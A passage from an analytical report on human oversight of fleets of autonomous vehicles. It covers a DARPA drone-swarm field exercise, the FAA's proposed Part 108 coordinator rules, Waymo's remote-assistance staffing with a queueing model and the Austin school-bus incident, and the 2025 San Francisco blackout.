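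On 16 November, visitors were watching, and the team wanted every vehicle out over the town immediately. Commander B would normally have let blocked vehicles free themselves, but this time within minutes began issuing orders to free them. During the 35 minutes that the visitors watched, 16 percent of the scores were in the overload range, compared with about 5 percent afterwards. The highest score of the exercise, 70, came seven minutes into the shift, when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their task or been neutralised. The day's longest stretch of overload came later, when the commander was again trying to work out which vehicles were active, neutralised or in need of batteries.

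In both cases, the commander was trying to recover situation awareness. A commander can choose a play in seconds, however many robots carry it out, but may have to inspect each robot individually to understand why 20 of them came back early.

The longest overload came the next day, when hardly any real vehicles were flying. The radio network that connected the swarm kept failing, and after each failure the team had to restart the network, the dispatcher and every vehicle. Wind gusts reached 28 miles an hour. When the team launched its drones, the display was not receiving their positions, and some of the older drones began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. The commander first tried to call those drones back about six minutes after the launch.

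After the exercise, commander A recalled feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the automatic choice of vehicles. During one shift with real and simulated drones, the dispatcher assigned both kinds, and commander A had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people on the ground. Another time, the display showed positions that were at least half a minute old, but the team kept giving orders. "We were flying blind," the commander said. Both commanders also found it tiring to answer colleagues' questions while directing the swarm.

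### What the "Yes" covers

The evidence from Adams and colleagues supports the claim that an expert with a good supporting team can direct roughly 100 real and simulated robots for a few hours and avoid overload most of the time. That claim is narrower than the "Yes!" with which they answer the question in their title. It still involves far more robots than the handful of vehicles in the laboratory experiments, and the robots worked outdoors, in wind and with unreliable communications.

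Unlike a newly trained operator, someone who helped build the system knows its faults and can guess what a silent robot is doing. DARPA intended to test this. Steinquest reports that the next step was to train a soldier to command the swarm at Fort Benning and assess the technology. Adams told The Corvallis Advocate, in *OSU Research*, that the work was a first step towards the data needed for large delivery fleets and not "a final solution".

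Many other people also supported the commanders. Raytheon's team had safety spotters, people who changed batteries, someone who ran the dispatcher, and someone who walked through the launch area reviving neutralised drones. Northrop's staffing is easier to count. Its operator worked with a commander, who made the plan, and a "swarm health engineer", who monitored the network and dealt with faulty robots. A field officer, eight or nine support staff and a supplier's network engineer brought the total to 13 or 14 people for 174 robots, or about 13 robots per person.

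Much of the fieldwork was needed because of short battery life and the test's safety rules, and Taranta and colleagues expect that need to decline. The health engineer is harder to do without. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate an error or command an individual robot, so a second person handled many of the exceptions. Counting only the three people who directed and monitored the swarm, there was one person for every 58 robots.

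The shifts lasted from 1 to 3.5 hours, while DARPA had envisaged missions of up to six hours. Commander B felt worn out towards the end of the longest shifts. All the shifts were eventful throughout, so they provide little evidence of whether someone could stay alert through a long shift in which almost nothing went wrong.

The teams could also tolerate losing vehicles. The drones that fell cost about $750 each and landed on a closed training ground, and the exercise continued. That makes it reasonable to let 90 vehicles run without checking each one. A delivery company flying over houses could not accept the same losses, and would not be allowed to under civil drone rules.

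The exercise's greatest weakness is how it measured success. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, and they measured the commanders' workload, but they did not record how many problems the commanders missed or how long they took to notice the others. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment with four drones, unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. A problem that a commander has missed does not raise the commander's heart rate, so a low workload score can accompany poor oversight. A swarm can also complete its mission while several members are lost or doing the wrong thing, because others take over their tasks. To test oversight, researchers would have to plant faults, such as a drone that reports the wrong position, and record how many the commander catches and how quickly.

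The tags also made the commander's job easier, because the robots' software could recognise them reliably and the display showed only the most relevant ones. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to identify real people and objects would make more mistakes, which might increase the commander's workload.

On the last afternoon, the two commanders ran the swarm together, each taking half of their team's area. Commander A, the only one wearing sensors, was never overloaded and found the work easier than before. Commander B, who also had to launch the mission plan, found it harder. B had to warn A about orders that might conflict, and could not always tell which commander had caused something near the boundary between their halves. The designers had not planned for two commanders, and the software's log did not record who gave each order.

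## Delivery drones and the US rules for one person overseeing many flights

In the United States, a delivery company needs permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before one person may oversee several drones at once. So far the FAA has given that permission company by company. In August 2025 it proposed general rules, known as Part 108, under which nobody would pilot the drones in the usual sense and the manufacturer would state how many one person can oversee.

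### From one pilot per drone to individual approvals

In 2014, the FAA first exempted drone companies from rules written for crewed aircraft, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026). These companies still needed a pilot with a licence for crewed aircraft (DroneLife, 2025). Part 107, the general rule for small drones that followed in 2016, requires pilots only to pass a knowledge test. But under section 107.35 (FAA, *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*), nobody may steer, command or act as visual observer for more than one drone at a time.

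Part 107 also requires the drone to stay within sight of its pilot or a chain of observers. A delivery company needs relief from both this rule and the limit of one drone per pilot. If the FAA waives only the one-drone limit, one person may fly several drones but has to keep them all in view, which suits a light show. Waiving only the sight rule lets the drones cross town, but each still needs its own pilot.

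Operators have therefore collected waivers. Pilot Institute, a drone-training school, gives the example of a pipeline company that needs 20 waivers to keep its inspections running. Delivery companies can instead obtain a certificate under Part 135, the rules for charter and commuter airlines, with exemptions from requirements written for aircraft with a pilot on board. The FAA counted seven such drone operators in 2025.

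This system has no general ratio of drones to pilots. The FAA bases each approval on one company's aircraft, area and procedures, so a ratio it accepts for one operator is little guide to what another could manage. The approved ratio is also a maximum, and a pilot may have far fewer drones in the air.

In 2021 the FAA set up a committee to design less piecemeal rules. The committee's members included the delivery companies Amazon Prime Air and Wing, and its 70 recommendations became the basis of Part 108, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

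### Who would decide the ratio

The FAA published its proposed Part 108 rule on 7 August 2025 (FAA, 2025). The final version went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Congress had set a deadline of 7 December 2026, and the review was still under way as that date approached (AVweb, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), so what follows describes the proposal.

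Part 108 would cover drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, at or below 400 feet (about 120 metres). The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights and for ensuring that staff are properly trained. A flight coordinator oversees the aircraft directly and intervenes if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate.

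The proposal contains no fixed number of aircraft per coordinator. Three parties would have a say in it:

- **The manufacturer** would publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions, according to Pilot Institute.
- **The company** could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, traces this duty to section 108.210(b).
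- **The regulator** would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case.

Part 108 would replace individual approvals for flying out of sight with a standard procedure, but the number of drones one person oversees would still depend a good deal on individual judgement. Michelle Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, complains in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* that the FAA calls its rule "scalable" without defining the word or saying how many drones at once it has in mind.

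According to DroneXL's (2025) guide to the proposal, a flight would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions require one. An aircraft that the FAA accepted without that requirement could therefore fly with nobody monitoring it. The fact sheet, however, lists the coordinator as a required position for operators that hold a certificate. Experts quoted in Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* also found the draft inconsistent about when a single supervisor may oversee a fleet.

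The manufacturer knows best how its aircraft behave and what its control software can show. But it has a commercial reason to publish a high ratio of aircraft to staff, because a drone that needs fewer staff is easier to sell. It also cannot know the customer's local weather, the quality of the radio network or how busy the coordinators are with other duties. The operating company's own duty therefore matters, and a careful operator would often assign more staff than the manual requires.

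The FAA proposes hard limits on fleet size for operators that fly under a permit, which lasts 24 months and is meant for simpler, less risky work. The fleet limit, the maximum aircraft weight and the population density allowed below the flight all vary with the purpose of the operation. Category 1 areas are more than a mile from any group of ten people, Category 3 areas are within a mile of a group of 25 or more, and Category 5 areas, the densest, are within half a mile of a group of 2,500 or more.

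| Permit | Most aircraft | Heaviest aircraft | Densest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb (25 kg) | Category 3 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 110 lb (50 kg) | Category 2 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Civic interest, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb (599 kg) | Category 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
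| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | Category 3 |
| Flight tests | No limit | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |

These figures limit the size of the company's fleet but don't set how many drones each coordinator can oversee. A delivery company with 100 drones could split them among five coordinators, or assign them all to one if the manufacturer's ratio allowed it and the company could justify the workload. To operate more than 100 drones, or to deliver in more densely populated areas, the company would need an operating certificate. Certified companies face a more thorough FAA review and closer oversight, and must run a formal system for finding and reducing risks, but they often have no limit on the number of aircraft.

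The FAA would require companies to record the time and duration of every flight and the staff assigned to it, so an inspector could work out how many aircraft each coordinator had at any minute. Companies would also report flight hours, unplanned landings and losses of control or communication. Together, these records would show the operator-to-agent ratio and the rate of serious exceptions, which outsiders rarely learn about any fleet.

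### What the aircraft would have to do alone

The coordinator could do little to rescue a drone in trouble. As DroneXL quotes the proposal, the FAA would not permit designs that rely on manual control through a stick, throttle, pedals or hobbyist joysticks. The coordinator could give only simple commands, such as a change of speed, height or heading. The aircraft would have to carry out these commands and remain stable on its own, even in bad weather or after an equipment failure.

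When the radio link fails, even those commands are unavailable. The FAA would require companies to ensure adequate radio coverage along the route and to have a procedure for lost communications. In practice, the drone must have that procedure stored on board. It might fly home, continue to its destination or land at a preselected site, and the right choice depends on its remaining battery and what is below it.

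Avoiding collisions also requires automation. Before take-off, software would compare the planned routes of different drones and resolve any overlap. In flight, it would check whether each drone was keeping to its plan, and the drone would steer away from other aircraft that broadcast their position. Outside companies, which the FAA calls automated data service providers, could supply some of these functions under FAA supervision. Relying on one provider would give a company a new source of correlated exceptions, because a single failure at the provider could affect every drone the company had in the air.

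The "emergency conditions" mentioned in section 108.210(b) could therefore matter far more than the normal workload. Suppose a coordinator has 20 drones, and each needs two minutes of help once in ten flying hours, for a total of four minutes of work an hour. If a thunderstorm closes the landing area, every drone needs a new destination. If each decision takes 30 seconds, the last drone waits nine and a half minutes for the coordinator's attention. If the drones have only five minutes of battery left, ten of them get no answer in time.

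Adding coordinators would solve this, but it would be expensive because the company would have to keep enough of them on duty during quiet hours to handle a storm. It is cheaper to let a coordinator divert the whole group with one command, or to have each drone choose its own landing site unless someone objects. Either way, how many aircraft one coordinator can safely oversee depends mainly on how good the drones' own fallback is. A drone waiting for instructions can hover only until its battery runs low.

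### Why the FAA would rely on machines and companies

The FAA reasons that the pilot of a crewed aircraft controls the flight from the cockpit and is responsible for its safety, but a drone has no pilot on board, and the industry has increasingly used technology to do the pilot's work. Under Part 107, people still fly small drones largely by hand, and many are individuals who may not know the rules, so it makes sense to test their knowledge. The agency expects drones flown under Part 108 to depend on their programming, so certifying the person would mean testing the wrong part of the system.

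The FAA would examine the aircraft instead. The manufacturer would test it against industry standards and submit what FlightGlobal describes as a "declaration of compliance", which the FAA would have to approve. Responsibility for the flight would move from an individual to the operating company, which decides on training, maintenance, staffing and where to fly. CSIS thinks this fits how companies run drone fleets. In its strategy report, the FAA argues more broadly that automation in aviation reduces reliance on individual decisions and actions.

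Much of the research on supervision supports the first half of this argument. Bainbridge's account of lost skills implies that a coordinator who seldom touches the controls would be a poor emergency pilot, and one who steered a single drone by hand would have to neglect the others. Limiting the coordinator to simple commands therefore rules out manual rescues that would often fail.

Company responsibility is harder to assess because it depends on whether anyone checks the company's work. Software needs better tests and inspections than pilots do, since a manufacturer's mistake in the software endangers every aircraft of that model, while a pilot's mistake usually endangers only one. CSIS finds that the proposal contains little on maintenance standards like those that repair stations for crewed aircraft must meet, and warns against routine flights without enough inspectors. The FAA plans to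 train a specialised drone inspectorate, but expects this to take several years.

### Disputes about the coordinator

Pilot Institute objected that coordinators would not have to pass a standard test. It compared them with aircraft dispatchers, who need a federal certificate and 200 hours of training at approved facilities (DroneXL, 2025). A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the particular drone model, and five hours every 12 months to stay current.

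Comparing the coordinator to a dispatcher is fair in one respect, since both look after several flights at once. But a dispatcher's flights have pilots on board who can deal with an emergency. The FAA can argue that its drones are designed to need less from the person on the ground, while a critic can argue that the coordinator is the only person left to step in. Five hours with a reliable drone may pass without a failure, so the requirement ensures familiarity with the display more than practice in emergencies. Simulated failures would be a better test than more hours of routine flight.

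The proposed limits on working time have a similar weakness. They guard against exhaustion but don't address the decline in attention during a quiet shift. Coordinators could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest before each shift and one day off a week.

Drone U's *Part 108*, a set of suggested comments from another training company, asks the FAA to let pilots or supervisors keep a manual override when conditions deteriorate. This might help when a drone is stable and has a good video link but is heading for a bad landing spot. It is less promising when a motor has failed or the link is broken, because a remote person may be unable to help. An override would also require enough staff to take over the coordinator's other drones, or one rescue could leave many of them unattended.

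### Disputes about who gives way

Other pilots worried more about collisions, and AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that more than half of the comments concerned the right of way. Today a drone must give way to every crewed aircraft. Under Part 108 it would still have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position by ADS-B, a radio system many aircraft carry, or by an approved alternative. It would also have to give way to all crewed aircraft near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone.

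The agricultural pilots' association NAAA warns in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". Crop-dusters work at the heights where the drones would fly. Daleo, a reporter for *Flying* magazine, found similar fears among the main associations of private and airline pilots, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found them among balloonists. Drones broadcast an identity signal, but DroneXL notes that crewed aircraft cannot receive it, so a pilot would have to spot a small drone by eye to yield to it.

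A coordinator could not make up for this. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* gives the drones' top speed as 87 knots. A drone at that speed and a light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots would close a gap of one nautical mile in about 17 seconds. Someone watching 20 drones on a screen cannot replace the observers once required near every drone, especially when the other aircraft sends no signal and may never appear on the screen.

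A sensor on the drone that detects aircraft that don't broadcast their position would remedy this, but the FAA proposes to require one only in the busier controlled airspace and over Category 5 areas. Some drone makers call even this limited requirement an unrealistic burden and want more crewed aircraft to broadcast their position. Private pilots' groups reply that many older aircraft cannot reasonably carry the equipment and that drone operators should be responsible for avoiding collisions. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, wants every aircraft to be electronically visible, but with small portable devices rather than full ADS-B. The FAA seems drawn to this approach, since it reopened the comment period until 11 February 2026 to ask about such devices.

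CSIS makes the most persuasive criticism. The number of people on the ground determines how much harm a falling drone can do, but it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are overhead. Farmland, for example, has few people but may have a crop-duster flying at 50 feet. CSIS would require drones to detect silent aircraft wherever they have a meaningful chance of meeting one, and would encourage electronic visibility as a second layer. That would cost drone operators more, but it would add protection where neither a coordinator nor the other pilot can be relied on to see the danger in time.

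The FAA may not go that far. According to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told an industry event that the published version was "very much what's coming". He also said the department had taken extra time to avoid locking itself into one technology, which leaves open how the final rule will treat detecting silent aircraft.

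## Waymo's remote assistance, about 70 people for 3,000 robotaxis

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 70 people on duty at any time in February 2026 to help a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars. Each of these remote assistants answers a question from one car, usually within seconds, and then takes the next question from whichever car sends it. They do not drive the cars, and unlike the flight coordinators in the FAA's proposal, they do not monitor them.

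Waymo gives these figures in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in a longer letter of 17 February 2026 from its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts. Markey had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Both documents are Waymo's own account, and outsiders have checked only parts of it.

### One request from start to finish

The car's software sends a request when it encounters an ambiguous situation. McNamara writes that the car may send one even when it could confidently proceed. The system matches the request with an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether the car is empty or clean. For a harder one, the assistant might have to suggest a path around an obstacle.

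The car stays in control while the assistant looks at the scene, and in the "vast majority" of cases the car resolves the question itself before an answer arrives. Otherwise, it can follow the answer, delay acting on it or reject it. In one of Waymo's published videos, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Once the request is over, the assistant returns to the pool.

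Assistants answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission and thinking time. McNamara gives no exact average and no figure for the slowest answers, which matter more to anyone stuck behind a waiting car. Transmission takes little of this time, with a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

If the connection fails, the car should find a place to pull over by itself. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the same principle for Aurora's driverless trucks, which must remain safe even if nobody answers. Both companies claim a safe fallback, but a stopped vehicle can still block traffic or be hit. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counts 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in roughly the first nine months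 of the year. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of them, though many of those were presumably ordinary stops in traffic.

### Specialists, training and shifts

Waymo gives the hardest cases to its Event Response Team, senior assistants who all work in the United States. They respond to collisions, talk to police and passengers, collect data for regulators and arrange towing. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

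A specialist can also move a stopped car off a fast road by making it creep from the traffic lane onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. According to McNamara, nobody had used this tool outside training.

About half of the assistants, including the whole specialist team, work in Arizona and Michigan. The rest work in two cities in the Philippines. If one centre has an outage, its work moves to another.

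Assistants practice on exercises that include simulations of real events, then must pass a test for each type of request. They recertify every six months. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and has to retrain before returning to live work. Managers measure both correctness and handling time, which can conflict because the easiest way to answer faster is to look less carefully.

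Typical shifts at Waymo last nine hours and overlap by an hour. A tired assistant can log out at any time and the system sends the work to someone else, which works well as long as enough colleagues are free. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while those at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

The laboratory findings on long periods of watching apply less directly to people who answer a stream of questions. The greater risk for them may be that, after giving the same answer to a hundred similar questions, they respond out of habit without examining the picture.

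In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and spent several days at one of the centres. McNamara reports that it confirmed Waymo's compliance with an industry guideline and examined whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. The audit is useful evidence that the training and procedures exist, but the public can't learn from it how often assistants are wrong. The guideline also comes from an industry consortium, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complains in its letters to the companies that it fails to identify the safety risks remote assistance could introduce.

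### What the published figures imply

The fleet has about 43 cars for each person on duty, but some of those cars are parked or charging. Mileage is more informative. Waymo's cars drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty round the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for about every 340 miles and 34 rides. Assuming cars average 15 mph when moving, about 1,600 are moving at a typical moment, or 23 per person. That ratio would be higher at busy times unless Waymo adds staff.

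If each assistant works 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 290 of them to keep 70 on duty around the clock, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* incorrectly reports the 70 on duty as the total number of remote assistants Waymo employs.

Waymo withholds the number of help requests, so outsiders can't tell how busy these people are. Markey had asked how often cars request help and how often the answer changes what the car does. McNamara calls the raw number "not material" because cars resolve so many requests themselves, and he treats it as a trade secret. He also withholds the log of incidents in which assistance played a part, the operating manuals and the company's internal ratios of operators to vehicles.

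The published figures set only a loose upper limit on the request rate, and the true rate could be a hundred times lower. If an answer takes 30 seconds, one person can give at most 120 an hour, so cars could receive no more than one answer every 2.8 miles. If it takes ten seconds, the limit is about one answer per mile.

Older figures don't show clearly how often people intervene. Markey's letter cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo reported only 21 "disengagements" of the driving system in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may be counts of different events, and nobody outside the company can reconcile them without a shared definition.

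McNamara has a point that a raw count would mislead. A cautious car that often requests help but rarely needs it may be safer than one that seldom requests it. But Waymo could publish much better measures of safety than the size of its staff: the number of answers that changed a car's plan, the longest waits and the share of answers that were wrong.

### Why a shared pool needs fewer people

The fan-out equation gives each operator a fixed set of vehicles, but Waymo's assistants share the whole fleet. A simple queueing model shows how much difference sharing makes. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions, except for the 70 staff and 3,000 cars. Suppose all 3,000 cars are running, each sends two requests an hour at random moments, and answers take 30 seconds on average, with the random variation that standard queueing formulas assume.

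The fleet then sends 6,000 requests an hour, which require 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours, of work. That is full-time work for 50 people. The 70 on duty are enough overall, but how long the cars wait depends on how the staff are organised.

| How the 70 people are organised | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 70 separate queues | 71% | 75 seconds |
| 10 groups of 7 | 32% | 5 seconds |
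| 2 groups of 35 | 4% | 0.1 seconds |
| One pool of 70 | 0.5% | Less than 0.01 seconds |

When all 70 assistants share one queue, a request waits only if everyone is busy, whereas with separate queues a car can wait for its own assistant while another is idle. Groups of seven achieve most of the gain, cutting the average wait from 75 seconds to five. Certification divides Waymo's staff into smaller groups, and a small group of specialists needs more spare capacity than the full pool to answer equally fast, especially because its jobs take longer. A collision that takes an hour to handle uses as much staff time as 120 ordinary answers.

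Assistants in a shared pool don't know what a car has been doing before they help it, which may also have slowed some operators in Lewis and colleagues' alarm experiments. But this would have to slow answers a great deal to outweigh the benefit of pooling. If unfamiliarity added five seconds to every answer in the model, about 9 percent of requests would wait, and the average wait would still be less than a second.

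A pooled team can also be close to its limit while waits are still short. If answers took 40 seconds instead of 30, the work would occupy 67 of the 70 people, yet the average wait would be only about seven seconds. At 45 seconds, the team could no longer keep up, and the backlog would grow by 400 requests an hour. A manager who looked only at waiting times would get little warning. The calculation also assumes that cars send requests independently, but a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 caused many of them to send requests at once.

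In the basic version of the model, the remote assistants are busy 71 percent of the time. Studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that performance got worse at about that level, so the assistants may give wrong answers even when they respond quickly.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

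An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

For most of this sequence, the system worked as intended. The car stopped, detected that it might be facing a school bus and sent the right question to a human. Waiting another minute would have done little harm, but the human's answer made the car start moving again.

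Waymo's main safeguard against a bad answer is that the car can reject it. This works best when the assistant suggests a path, because the car can detect a cyclist or a wall in the way. It works much less well when the car requests help interpreting something. The car requested help with the signals because its own reading of them was uncertain, so it had little basis for overruling the reply. The road ahead was clear, and driving on was illegal and dangerous only because children might step out.

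A better rule would treat the two answers differently, because a wrong "yes" only briefly delays the car, while a wrong "no" can put a child at risk. Waymo could require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. In the queueing model, getting a second opinion on one request in a hundred adds only half a person's work. A second opinion would help less if both assistants saw the same unclear picture and made the same mistake.

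The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered wrongly, and the case was still open when it published its account. The incident was one of a series. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update in December 2025. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more incident on 25 March.

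The Austin school district reported these cases, and the bus in the January case carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. Waymo's assistants respond only to requests, so if a car passes a bus without recognising a problem, no assistant sees it. Any team that sees only exceptions may likewise depend on outsiders to catch the errors its agents don't recognise.

### Markey's criticisms and the companies' replies

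In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), Markey's office summarises the replies from all seven companies. The table combines that report with the companies' letters. One-way delay is the time a message takes to travel between vehicle and assistant.

| Company | Where assistants work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 abroad |
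| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not given |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 at worst |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |

The report's most important finding is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the claim that the cars are autonomous. The companies reply that the car does all the driving, so a request for advice is not a failure of autonomy. Motional did say that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. That shows the software has improved at one task, but the total number of requests could have fallen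 or risen.

What happens when a remote assistant's answer is late or wrong matters more for safety than whether the car counts as autonomous. The companies have a reasonable defence on late answers, because their vehicles can stop or pull over. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can always reach a safe place without help. The companies also say that a car would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites the Austin case as evidence against this. That criticism is justified, at least for questions about what the car's sensors detect.

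The criticism of transmission delays is weaker. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has set such a limit for remote assistance. An assistant who takes several seconds to answer a stationary car loses little from another tenth of a second, whereas a remote driver needs a current picture at every moment. The delay matters more for Tesla, which allows remote driving and gave no figure for its delays. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

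Markey also objects to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who hold local driving licences but not American ones. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules and reserves the most complex cases for US staff. A test on American road rules seems a sensible minimum for this work. The Austin case is poor evidence for Markey's objection, although the report uses it to question whether the assistant had a US licence or saw an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so neither distance nor a short delay easily explains the mistake.

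In his February letter, Markey warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. Waymo's assistants do not have that control, and the company says it encrypts connections and restricts access to its centres. An intruder could still send false answers, and the Austin case shows that a car may act on one.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. His office also promised a bill with standards for assistants' location and qualifications, for delays, and for reporting. The reporting rules would probably help most, since regulators can hardly set sensible limits for the rest without knowing how often assistance fails.

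### How Tesla, Zoox and Cruise organised the work

Tesla's operators also answer requests from a queue, and software assigns the requests. They can do more than Waymo's, such as nudging a car forwards or backwards, changing its destination or rebooting its systems. If everything else fails, an operator can take control while the car is stationary and drive it, with software limiting the speed to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. This reduces the harm from a stuck car, but it occupies one operator for the whole manoeuvre, so it would be a slow way to move many cars.

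Zoox, which Amazon owns, says it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. If they have too much work, it can call in more staff, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last option is unusual, because most companies treat the fleet as fixed and adjust the staff. In the queueing model, if answers slowed to 45 seconds, the company would have to withdraw a third of the cars to bring the workload back to what 50 people can handle. Withdrawing cars should work well when requests rise gradually, but it would be less useful in a sudden emergency, because cars with passengers cannot leave the road at once.

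Zoox and Tesla have also had less chance to test these arrangements at scale. In early October 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported that Zoox was about to launch paid rides in Las Vegas and that Tesla was moving its closing time in Austin from 10 to 11 p.m.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, appears to have needed far more people. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), drawing on a 2024 *New York Times* investigation, puts its staffing at 1.5 workers per car. That is more than 60 times Waymo's ratio of 70 people to 3,000 cars, but Waymo's figure covers only people on duty. If Cruise's covers everyone on the payroll, it is fairer to compare it with the roughly 290 assistants Waymo would need to fill its shifts, or about one for every ten cars. The gap is then about 15 to one. It would shrink further if Cruise's figure included other support workers, since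 Waymo also relies on depots with about 70 workers each, according to Jalopnik. Cruise's figure shows that early robotaxis could require a lot of labour, but it can't be used to measure how much more efficient Waymo has become.

### Staffing a fleet of 20,000

Waymo's fleet has grown since it published its staffing figures. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports 4,000 cars in October 2026 and a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 and reports that the service already averages more than half a million paid rides a week. Press reports in September still used February's figure of 70 assistants. If that number has not changed, there are now about 57 cars per assistant.

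At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would require 467 people on duty. The queueing model suggests that Waymo could manage with fewer, because random peaks matter less in a larger pool. At the assumed request rate, about 383 people would keep the share of delayed requests at 0.5 percent, but they would be busy 87 percent of the time. A larger pool doesn't make it any safer to keep people that busy all day. Keeping them busy 70 percent of the time would take 476 people, slightly more than the February ratio gives.

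Any large improvement in the ratio therefore has to come from cars that need less help. If 70 people were on duty for 20,000 cars, requests per car would have to fall by 85 percent to keep the workload where it was in February. McNamara says requests per mile have already fallen materially and he expects them to keep falling. Without the request rate, outsiders cannot tell whether requests are falling fast enough.

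## The San Francisco blackout, when many robotaxis asked for help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross. That evening, so many cars sent this request that the assistants fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions, buses, fire engines and an ambulance. Requests like these are correlated exceptions, in which many agents need help at once because of a shared cause.

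### From the first dark signals to the suspension of service

Most of the timings come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) wrote one. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, wrote the other, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

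Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon, and its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At 2:18 p.m., dispatchers sent firefighters to the substation whose failure caused the outage. The first crew found a Waymo car blocking traffic there and had to move it to make room for other units.

At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back to its depots because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept carrying passengers. Around the same time, the city's emergency dispatchers started phoning Waymo's hotline for first responders.

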